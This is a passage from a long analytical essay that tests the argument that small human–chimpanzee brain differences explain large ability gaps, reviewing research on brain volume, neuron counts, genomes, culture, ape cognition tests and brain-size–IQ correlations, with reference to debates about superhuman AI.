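Anatomists can scan brains, weigh them and count their cells, which makes brains easier to measure than minds. They can therefore test directly whether the physical differences between human and chimpanzee brains are small.

### Three times or four times

Judging by skull measurements, the human brain is about 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the average volume inside the braincase, which is close to the volume of the brain, as 405 millilitres in chimpanzees and 1,330 in living humans. Some writers say the human brain is three times as large, and others, including Yudkowsky, say four.

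Brain scans can give a higher ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size. Xiang, Crow and Roberts (2019), in *Cerebral torque is human specific and unrelated to brain size*, compared scans of 91 people and 78 chimpanzees by fitting the smallest possible box around each cerebrum, the large folded part that makes up most of the brain. The human boxes were on average 1.57 times as long, 1.57 times as high and 1.54 times as wide, which gives 3.8 times the volume. The choice of people probably explains most of the discrepancy. These volunteers, from Edinburgh and Oxford, had an average intracranial volume of 1,540 millilitres, well above the 1,330 that Tattersall and colleagues give for living humans. Dividing 1,540 by the chimpanzee volume of 405 millilitres also gives 3.8.

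Writers on human evolution also use "fourfold" for the growth in brain size since the earliest human ancestors. Tattersall and colleagues apply it to the seven million years of the human lineage, starting from *Sahelanthropus*, a fossil from Chad whose braincase held 360 to 370 millilitres, less than a living chimpanzee's. Even from that starting point, the increase is fourfold only for Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, whose skulls average 1,499 millilitres. Living people's brains are a little over three times as large as living chimpanzees'.

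### Counting neurons

Two brains of the same size can hold very different numbers of neurons, so volume is only a rough guide to a brain's computing hardware. Textbooks long put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. In 2007, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists where that figure came from, and none could cite an original source.

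The established way to count neurons is stereology, in which researchers count the cells in small samples of thin brain slices and multiply up. It is slow, and it can be inaccurate if the samples are few and the density of neurons varies from place to place. Herculano-Houzel and Lent invented an alternative, the isotropic fractionator, which removes the unevenness. As *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes, researchers dissolve the tissue in a detergent solution, collect the cell nuclei and shake the liquid until they spread evenly. They then dye the nuclei and count them in small samples under a microscope. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so this gives the total number of cells. A second stain marks NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of nearly all neurons, to show what share of the cells are neurons. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*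 (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) compared two versions of this method with stereology on the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee and got similar results.

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which perception, planning and language depend. Another 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to some kinds of thinking.

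Those averages come from the brains of four men. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) concludes that, with so small a sample, the average for men could lie between 73 and 99 billion neurons. He also concludes that a later study of five elderly women implies an average between 61 and 73 billion. In reply, Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original figure and stresses how difficult it is to study human brains after death.

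The best direct count for chimpanzees covers the cortex of one hemisphere. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, sampled 742 places and estimated 3.7 billion neurons, or about 7.4 billion for both hemispheres. The human cortex therefore has about 2.2 times as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, a smaller gap than the one in volume. The ratio is uncertain because human counts vary widely. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, which give ratios from 1.4 to 2.8.

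### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel also found that the relation between the size of a brain and its number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. If M is the mass of the brain and N the number of neurons, then approximately

M ∝ N^1.55 in rodents, and M ∝ N^1.06 in primates.

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 35 times heavier, but a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times heavier. Rodent neurons get larger as the brain gains more of them, while the average size of primate neurons hardly changes. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion neurons, while the 75-gram brain of a capybara, a giant rodent, has only 1.6 billion. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh about 35 kilograms.

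Herculano-Houzel derived the primate rule without human data and then applied it to humans. The rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, and the human count of 86 billion is only 7 per cent lower. She calls the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain" because it has about as many neurons as one would expect in any primate brain that large. The same rule gives about 27 billion neurons for a chimpanzee brain of 400 grams, so the human brain has a little over three times as many.

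The rule fits the cortex less well. It predicts 25 billion cortical neurons for a typical primate brain of human size, but humans have 16 billion, more than a third fewer. Herculano-Houzel describes this as slightly below expectations, which seems to understate the gap. The predicted total is right mainly because four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, where people have somewhat more than the rule predicts. Still, having fewer cortical neurons than expected doesn't support the view that human brains have exceptional hardware.

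The step from chimpanzee to human is also ordinary by primate standards. Herculano-Houzel notes that the human brain is about three times the size of a gorilla's, which is about three times the size of a baboon's. She suggests that the benefit of extra neurons might grow much faster than their number, or jump at some threshold, but she cannot test either idea with her cell counts.

### Elephants and whales

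Good credited whales with three times as many neurons as humans. Elephants do have that many, according to Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because elephants need them to control the trunk or to communicate with very low sounds. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human's but a third as many neurons. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, found a similar pattern in a whale.

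| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | about 27 billion (predicted) | 7.4 billion |
| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant and whale figures each come from a single animal, and researchers who use stereology get much higher numbers for whales. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues examined ten long-finned pilot whales, a species of dolphin, and estimated 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice the human figure from the same method. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't explain why humans are cleverer than whales. Another group estimated 43.1 billion for killer whales.

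*Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, describes the dispute. An earlier stereological study estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the new count, from a sample of no more than 215 neurons per brain. Herculano-Houzel's group argues that samples this small are unreliable because neuron density varies so much across the cortex. The same objection applies to Mortensen and colleagues, who counted an average of 198 neurons per brain. If their figure is also four times too high, which nobody has shown, pilot whales have about 9 billion cortical neurons, fewer than humans. Herculano-Houzel's collaborators have examined only one pilot whale, from a related species. They estimated 11.8 billion neurons, when she had predicted about 3 billion. She told the blog's author that the specimen had been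 in preservative for so long that they couldn't be sure which cells were neurons.

Brain size alone does not determine ability, because an elephant's brain is three times as large as a person's. If the low counts of cortical neurons in whales are right, humans have the most of any animal in these comparisons, and neuron number remains a plausible explanation of human abilities. If the high counts are right, the explanation must lie largely in how the neurons are connected and what they do.

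### Differences other than size

Human and chimpanzee brains have nearly all the same parts. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, a 2024 review, finds few anatomical differences in kind between the brains of humans and other primates. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, on which human language depends, have counterparts in other primates that also seem important for communication.

The proportions do differ, though researchers disagree about the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that is important for planning and abstract thought. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that it holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in humans, monkeys and a galago, but they did not study any non-human apes. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) included chimpanzees and found that the prefrontal region's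 share of the cortex is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. The difference was larger, at 1.7 times, for the white matter beneath it, which consists mostly of the fibres that connect neurons over long distances. Both results can be true if human prefrontal neurons are no more numerous than expected but have more room for connections.

Human brains are also more often twisted than chimpanzee brains, with the right hemisphere protruding at the front and the left at the back. Anatomists call this twist the cerebral torque. Xiang and colleagues found it in 60 per cent of people but only 31 per cent of chimpanzees, not far from the 25 per cent that chance would give with four possible arrangements. Among people, the size of the twist was unrelated to the size of the brain, so it is not just a side effect of having a larger brain. Many researchers suspect a link with language,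 which mostly depends on the left hemisphere, but the torque's function is unknown.

Individual neurons have a similar structure in humans and chimpanzees but differ in size and branching, which neuron counts don't measure. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* reports that in chimpanzees, as in humans and macaques, neurons have more complex branches in the prefrontal cortex than in regions that handle sensation and movement. Dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, are longer and more heavily branched in human pyramidal neurons than in chimpanzee ones, so human neurons can combine signals from more sources.

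Much of the difference in brain size seems to come from slower development in humans. Researchers can watch the progenitor cells that give rise to neurons in organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human and chimpanzee stem cells. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, one phase of progenitor division lasts 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees, and human progenitors may also go through more rounds of division early on. If every progenitor splits into two more progenitors, one additional round doubles the eventual number of neurons and two quadruple it, so fewer than two would account for the whole threefold difference. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher intelligence* adds that human brains continue their fast foetal growth into early infancy, through changes in how strongly a few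 regulatory genes act.

Some of the genes involved exist only in humans. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie et al., 2025) links *SRGAP2C*, *ARHGAP11* and *NOTCH2NL* to the evolution of the frontal cortex. *NOTCH2NL* keeps progenitor cells dividing for longer before they become neurons, and the human-specific version of *ARHGAP11* increases the number of progenitors. *SRGAP2C* acts later, and in mice it makes the connections between neurons more numerous and slower to mature. All three genes began as accidental copies of older ones, so genes did not have to evolve from scratch to have large effects on the brain.

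### What "about 1 per cent" counts

The claim that humans and chimpanzees differ in about 1 per cent of their DNA goes back to the first chimpanzee genome, published in 2005. Researchers lined up the stretches of the two genomes that clearly corresponded, about 2.4 billion letters out of roughly 3 billion, and found that 1.23 per cent of those letters, or about 30 million, differed. This figure counts only single-letter differences within those stretches and leaves out any stretches that one genome lacks, repeats or has in a different place. *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for comparing genomes, later lined up 2.8 billion letters from more complete versions of the genomes and found a difference of 1.93 per cent, possibly in part because it counted more small insertions and deletions.

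Yoo and colleagues published nearly complete genomes of six ape species in 2025, including the highly repetitive regions that earlier projects left out. They report that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either fails to line up with another or does not match it one to one. This range counts missing, repeated and rearranged stretches of DNA, so it does not correct the 1 per cent figure, which counts single-letter differences. It also covers all the apes they compared, including gorillas and the siamang, a kind of gibbon, so it is not a measurement of humans against chimpanzees. Some of the mismatch reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA, and much of the DNA concerned has no known effect on the brain. Between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent of the corresponding human genes appear in the ape genomes, though just over 1,000 genes seem to have been gained, duplicated or lost relative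 to humans.

The new genomes help brain research mainly by letting researchers properly examine duplicated regions, where genes such as *NOTCH2NL* arose and which the familiar percentage largely leaves out. But no percentage of DNA can show how different two brains are, because millions of changed letters may do nothing, while one extra copy of a gene may help enlarge the cortex.

### Six million years

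Yoo and colleagues date the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, from 2024, gives about 7 million. Bostrom's 250,000 generations, at 25 years each, fit Yoo and colleagues' estimate. Most of the growth in brain size took only part of the time since the split. *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived between about 3.9 and 3 million years ago, had a braincase only about a tenth larger than a chimpanzee's. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* quotes Herculano-Houzel as saying that brains began to grow steadily about 1.8 million years ago and tripled in size over the next 1.5 million years.

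Evolution builds a complicated mechanism by adding parts, each of which takes time to spread through a population. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage in leaving offspring takes about 2,000 generations to reach everyone. If each part were useful only once the previous one had spread, there would be time for only about 125 parts in 250,000 generations, even if each new mutation appeared as soon as it was needed. Stronger advantages would speed this up, and unrelated mutations can spread at the same time, so the total number of changes could be far larger. The limit on dependent steps makes it unlikely that humans have an elaborate new organ of reasoning with no forerunner in other apes, but there was plenty of time to evolve a brain that grows for longer and has different proportions.

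The changes may still have been important, because a tiny change in DNA can have a large effect on an ability that chimpanzees lack. Geneticists discovered the role of the gene *FOXP2* in speech by studying a large family in which a fault in that one gene caused a speech and language disorder. The case does not show that a single mutation gave humans language, since breaking a mechanism is much easier than building one.

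### Small in size, in genes or in design

Human brains have about three times the volume and total neurons of chimpanzee brains, and probably closer to twice the cortical neurons. This gap is large compared with the differences between people, but it is no larger than the gap between a baboon and a gorilla, and it did not require a new way of packing neurons. If premise 2 is about hardware in this sense, the measurements support it.

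The genetic version of the argument is harder to defend because the size of the difference depends on what is counted. It is 1.23 per cent by one measure, but much larger if the parts of the genome that don't line up are included. It would be more useful to know how many genetic changes affected the brain and how much each one did, but nobody does. The three human-specific genes are a start on a list of those changes.

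The gap in design between human and chimpanzee brains is small if design means the kinds of parts a brain has. The shared anatomy, the primate scaling rule and the short time available for evolution all suggest that humans have few new kinds. The gap may not be small if design includes how the parts are connected, because human brains have more white matter beneath the prefrontal cortex, more heavily branched neurons and an asymmetry that chimpanzees lack. Wiring is part of a mind's algorithm, so these differences don't refute premise 2, but they make it less clear that hardware produced the difference in ability. Yudkowsky's view that most of that difference is algorithmic fits the anatomy, but the anatomy can't confirm it, because there is no measure comparable to a neuron count for how much better one wiring plan is than another.

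## Whether the small gap explains the large difference in ability

Premise 3 of the hardware-gap argument is that the small difference between human and chimpanzee brains explains much of the large difference in what the two species can do. Brain scans and cell counts cannot test this premise, because brains, tools, diet and social life all changed during the same few million years. Yudkowsky argues that larger brains must have brought better thinking to make up for the extra energy they use. His critics attribute most of the difference in ability to language and culture.

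### What the growth of the brain shows

The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and Yudkowsky asks why natural selection did not favour using that energy elsewhere. In a species near equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about as many surviving offspring whether it goes to the brain or to the immune system. If it added more through the immune system, individuals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immunity would leave more descendants until the difference disappeared.

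Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithm, so that it does the same thinking on 19 per cent of the body's energy. If the animal already thinks well enough to outwit deer and would gain nothing from thinking better, its descendants should evolve smaller brains and save the energy. The same should happen if extra neurons add little to thinking. But if more thinking still leads to more offspring, each neuron is now more useful, and brains should grow. The brains of human ancestors did grow, so Yudkowsky infers that during this period better thinking kept leading to more offspring and larger brains kept improving thinking.

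Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. In Yudkowsky's example, when light becomes cheaper, people may light so many more rooms that their total bill goes up.

A small model shows how much this argument can establish. Let S be the size of the brain and e the efficiency of its algorithm, so that it does eS units of thinking. Suppose the benefit of thinking is k√(eS) and the cost of the brain is cS. (The square root is an arbitrary choice that makes each extra unit of thinking worth less than the last.) The benefit exceeds the cost by most when

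S = k²e / 4c².

If the algorithm becomes three times as efficient, the best size for the brain triples, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. But the best size also triples if the cost c falls by 42 per cent, or if the payoff k rises by 73 per cent, with no change in the algorithm. Cooking may have lowered the cost, since cooked food yields more energy and needs less gut to digest. Having more useful things to learn from other people may have raised the payoff. The growth of the brain therefore shows that more thinking was worthwhile, but not whether the cause was a better algorithm, a lower cost or a higher payoff.

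Yudkowsky credits most of the change to the algorithm. He uses the size difference only to rebut people who argue that superhuman intelligence is out of reach because each step up requires exponentially more hardware. The step from *Australopithecus* to humans did not take even a hundredfold increase.

He also explains how hardware could matter a great deal even if most of the improvement was in the algorithm. A better algorithm gives little advantage to an animal with a spider-sized brain. Mutations with small advantages spread slowly and often die out by chance, so if every improvement gave a thousandth of the advantage, most would never become established. Larger brains could therefore have increased the benefit of better algorithms, which in turn could have made still larger brains worth the energy they use.

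This growth did not continue to the present. Ice Age *Homo sapiens* had larger brains than living people, and Neanderthals may have too. Difficult births would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but many people with somewhat larger heads than average were born safely. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong recently. Either extra neurons stopped improving thought or better thought stopped leading to more children, and the fossil record is not enough to tell which.

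### Language and cumulative culture

The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves. The writer Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the difference between modern humans and chimpanzees "zero-to-one", because only humans have symbolic language and build on their ancestors' inventions. Vinding argues that nobody can repeat such a step. Physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a smarter mind could improve those predictions only slightly, a much smaller change than going from no physics to today's physics.

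He also points out that most of the leap came long after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The first members of *Homo sapiens* probably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as people have now, but had no one to teach them. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and writing about 5,000. Growth in brain size does not explain the progress from the first farmers to the Moon landing.

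The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops this explanation in *The Secret of Our Success*. The forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises his evidence. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often died unless the local people taught them how to live there, although they had the same brains as the locals. Some small populations lost the ability to make complex things such as boats after they became isolated. Henrich also thinks culture changed the body. Processing food let people manage with smaller stomachs and larger brains. Larger brains could absorb more culture, and more culture increased the advantage of a large brain.

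The person who started that discussion also points out that chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet they do not control leopards and are sometimes killed by them. If power rose in proportion to intelligence, we would expect cleverer species to dominate others throughout nature. Only humans do so on a large scale, which suggests that they have something other clever animals lack.

Human ability requires both the brain and culture, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the difference in ability each one explains. Suppose that landing on the Moon requires both a human brain and ten thousand years of accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees given only human brains would be a small band with simple tools, and chimpanzees given only the knowledge could not use it. Whichever is added second then appears to explain the whole achievement. Premise 3 is therefore true if it means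 that chimpanzees with human brains could eventually have reached the Moon, and false if it means that the difference in brains would have taken them there without culture.

Vinding's "zero" is also open to doubt. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, a 2026 review, describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers apply a double standard by assuming that differences between human groups are cultural while demanding proof that differences between ape groups come from imitation or teaching. If apes have some culture, humans improved an existing ability instead of starting from zero. Almost any large improvement also looks like a step from zero to one if the category is narrow enough. Language can arrive only once, but printing and calculus also went from nothing to something, so other steps of this kind may remain.

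### Apes and children on the same tests

If humans differ from apes mainly in their ability to learn from each other, young children should outperform apes at social tasks before they outperform them at anything else. If humans have more general intelligence, children should be ahead by about the same amount on every task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), which compared 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from starting school.

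Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two amounts and getting food with a stick. The social tasks included following another person's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do. In the social learning task, participants watched a person solve a problem that was simple but not obvious, then tried it themselves. The scores are average percentages of correct answers.

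| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children of that age have brains more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, but those tested did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for living in a cultural group, and that children use these skills to learn their other abilities from the people around them.

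The scores are more mixed than this summary suggests. Without the social learning task, which had only three trials, the children's lead on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The two groups scored equally on causality because each did better on different tasks. Only 23 per cent of the children used the stick successfully, against 74 per cent of the chimpanzees, but the children did clearly better at the three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as inferring from a noise which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. Such an understanding would be a more general ability than a talent for culture. Participants could also score by guessing on 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and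 guessing makes the better and worse performers look more alike.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* criticises how apes are compared with children. In representative studies that found humans superior, all of the apes and none of the children were in cages, and the two groups also differed in age and relevant preparation. Herrmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by seating the children, like some of the apes, behind a plastic window. Their apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects. The chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks, so their surroundings probably did not lower their performance on every kind of task. But every experimenter was human, which may have mattered much more for reading gestures and copying than for counting.

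These tests may also be poor at detecting the effects of a larger brain. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys did about as well as apes on them, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, whose brains are a small fraction of the size of a chimpanzee's. If ravens and chimpanzees get similar scores, equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that a larger brain makes no difference.

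Older children do outperform chimpanzees on tasks that aren't social. *The shifting shelf task* presented children and 52 chimpanzees with two shelves holding the same four boxes, and the correct box depended on the shelf. The chimpanzees did about as well as children of three and four but worse than children of five. The five-year-olds' advantage might come from two more years of human company or of brain development. The experiment cannot separate these causes, and neither can any comparison that follows ordinary children as they grow up.

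### Chimpanzee working memory

Vinding and the summary of Henrich's book also argue against the brain explanation by claiming that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. Working memory is the ability to keep a few things in mind while using them, as in mental arithmetic. If chimpanzees were better at something so basic, it would be harder to claim that human brains are simply more powerful.

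The evidence for the claim comes mainly from a chimpanzee called Ayumu. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported on six chimpanzees that had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared in random places for 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, and then turned into white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Guessing would succeed once in 120 tries. Ayumu got about 79 per cent right and did almost as well at this speed as when the numerals stayed up three times as long. None of nine university students came close, but Ayumu's mother scored below the students' average.

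Ayumu had practised extensively, unlike the students. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, trained two students who substantially outperformed him. These samples are tiny, as was the original study's, but the results remove the evidence that Ayumu could do something humans cannot. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023) found that Ayumu and another chimpanzee still responded faster than people, in about 0.7 seconds compared with 1 to 1.5 seconds, but the people were again beginners.

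Other researchers put chimpanzees' working memory well below that of humans. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews the experiments and estimates that chimpanzees can hold one to three items in mind, compared with the traditional figure of five to nine for adult humans. It places chimpanzees level with children aged four or five, and argues that the increase in capacity made possible complex human abilities such as reasoning about reasoning. Read first derived the chimpanzee figure from differences in how well chimpanzees crack nuts, an indirect measure of memory.

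A 2019 experiment gave higher estimates. Chimpanzees searched a set of boxes for food and had to avoid the ones they had already opened. According to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, the best performers remembered at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. In the University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Christoph Voelter, one of the researchers, compared their performance to that of seven-year-old children. The estimates probably differ because remembering where one has looked is a different task from keeping several steps of a plan in mind. But both Read and Voelter compare chimpanzees to children, so there does seem to be a gap in working memory between individual adult humans and chimpanzees for culture to build on.

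### One-time thresholds

A one-time threshold brings a large benefit only when it is first crossed. If cumulative culture was such a threshold, a still better brain might bring only modest gains. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously and writes out several rounds of argument on both sides.

One objection is that humans greatly outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, and whatever part of human success comes from numbers or writing cannot also be credited to better brains. The reply is that chimpanzees could not use these advantages. Even if a device transferred skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

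The objector answers that, even so, no single brain discovered and harnessed electricity. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking across centuries, and a species can cross that threshold only once. Yudkowsky then suggests that humans might be only 1 per cent of the way past it, because they cannot pass on a complete skill. A physics student needs years to learn what a teacher already knows. Minds that could copy themselves and their skills would accumulate knowledge much better.

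But passing on the first 1 per cent of what one knows might bring most of the benefit. In the objector's example, a thousand beings that pass on a little of their knowledge could outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing. A thousand that pass on everything, however, could not outdo a hundred million that pass on a little. Yudkowsky doubts that real processes follow such a neat pattern when transmission is noisy. He also asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing if the first step brought nearly all the benefit.

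How the benefit grows depends on what limits the stock of knowledge. Suppose each generation makes d discoveries and retains a fraction r of what it inherits. The stock levels off when the new discoveries just replace what people forget, which happens at

d / (1 − r).

A species that retains nothing has only d discoveries at any time. One that retains half has 2d, one that retains 90 per cent has 10d, and one that retains 99.9 per cent has 1,000d. In this model, the last improvements in transmission add far more discoveries than the first. The reverse is true if each person can learn only a certain amount in a lifetime, or if useful discoveries begin to run out, because better retention then soon stops helping. Minds that learn faster could overcome the limit on learning in a lifetime, but not the shortage of useful discoveries.

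Several kinds of evidence could distinguish between these possibilities. The printing press improved the transmission of knowledge without changing brains. But the factories of the Industrial Revolution came more than three centuries after Gutenberg, and printing began in China centuries before him without an industrial revolution there, so it is hard to say how much printing itself contributed. Some isolated populations lost their boats, which suggests that gains still depend on how many people share knowledge, and how well they share it, long after the threshold.

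Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial skills for culture had probably not yet developed in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, because there are few signs of elaborate cultural differences between groups from that time. Yet *Homo erectus* already had a brain about twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If they are right, the brain first doubled in size without much cumulative culture, which would mean that larger brains were useful for other reasons. The evidence is thin, because most products of culture other than stone tools do not survive, and even simple toolmaking may have required a teacher.

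The AI researcher Paul Christiano offers a different explanation for why the change was so sudden. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he argues that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that were better at making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it would be unsurprising if a few simple changes made chimpanzees much better at those things. On this view, the gain was large because selection had not already been improving these abilities, and one should not expect another such gain in an ability that has been under strong selection all along. But natural selection did not favour human ancestors for theoretical physics either, so by the same reasoning some simple changes to the human brain might make people much better at it.

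*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that when humans suddenly began to accumulate culture, they could keep an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost in each generation, and that AI development has no comparable gain left to make. This argument concerns how suddenly machines might improve and doesn't settle how capable they could become.

Yudkowsky finds it easy to believe that humans crossed some important thresholds, but harder to believe that such a young species is 99 per cent of the way past them rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent. He is most sceptical of the idea that every large threshold is now in the past. He considers a threshold of understanding, past which a mind can think about anything, less plausible than a threshold of communication. In a sense every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice,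 but inventions continue. He admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute such claims. His confidence comes from abilities that humans obviously lack, such as running on more hardware or rewriting their own algorithms. Here the argument rests on what machines could do, and the comparison with chimpanzees no longer supports the conclusion.

### Brain size and IQ

People who grow up in the same society share much of their culture but have brains of different sizes. If larger brains improve thinking, people with larger brains should score at least slightly higher on tests, on average.

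People with larger brains tend to score higher on IQ tests, but the relation is weak. It is usually measured by the correlation r, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when each exactly predicts the other. The first study to compare brain size with IQ by scanning healthy men found a correlation of 0.51. Later studies found much lower correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. It also repeated the calculation with many different ways of selecting and analysing the studies. Most reasonable choices gave results in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because researchers were more likely to report strong results.

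In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) studied one large group instead of many small ones. Among 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 with a brain scan and at least one cognitive test score, total brain volume had a correlation of 0.276 with a general intelligence factor calculated from four tests. An earlier study of 13,608 people from the same project found a correlation of 0.19 using a single test, so test quality matters. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that an analysis restricted to healthy adults and better tests found a correlation of 0.39.

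The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in scores that goes with brain size, which is about 6 per cent for a correlation of 0.24 and about 8 per cent for 0.276. Some of that share may not be an effect of size, because good nutrition or few infections in childhood could produce both a larger brain and a higher score. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must be able to make up for size.

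These figures allow a rough test of whether size explains the gap between species. In the UK Biobank sample, the average brain volume was 1,168 millilitres, with a standard deviation of 111 across everyone and perhaps 90 within each sex. A correlation of 0.276 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger score about 4 IQ points higher on average. If that relation held down to about the size of a chimpanzee's brain, which is less than a third of the human size, it would predict an IQ 30 to 40 points below average. People with such scores talk, tell stories and learn a great deal that no chimpanzee can.

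The extrapolation goes far outside the range of healthy human brains, so it can't be taken literally. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges the temptation to apply the correlation to human evolution and to differences between species, but warns against treating brain size as a direct stand-in for intelligence. Still, the mismatch counts against the simplest version of premise 3. If the effect of size among people is any guide, size accounts for only a small part of the difference between people and chimpanzees, and the rest must come from wiring, from culture, or from some threshold of size below which human abilities fail.

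### Einstein and the average person

Yudkowsky, like Muehlhauser, holds that Einstein and an average person are close together on an absolute scale of intelligence, with the chimpanzee and the mouse far below. He uses the comparison to argue that people mistake the human range for most of the scale and so fail to imagine how much lies above it. The comparison also seems to show that minds are easy to improve, since tiny differences in the brain separate an average person from a genius. Von Neumann, for example, did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, but his brain was not twice as large.

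The Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes finding this argument convincing at first and then doubting it. If the range of human ability were so narrow, a machine that reached the level of a poor player of some game should pass the champion almost immediately, but in chess this took decades. Vinding cites the same history to argue that the human range is wide.

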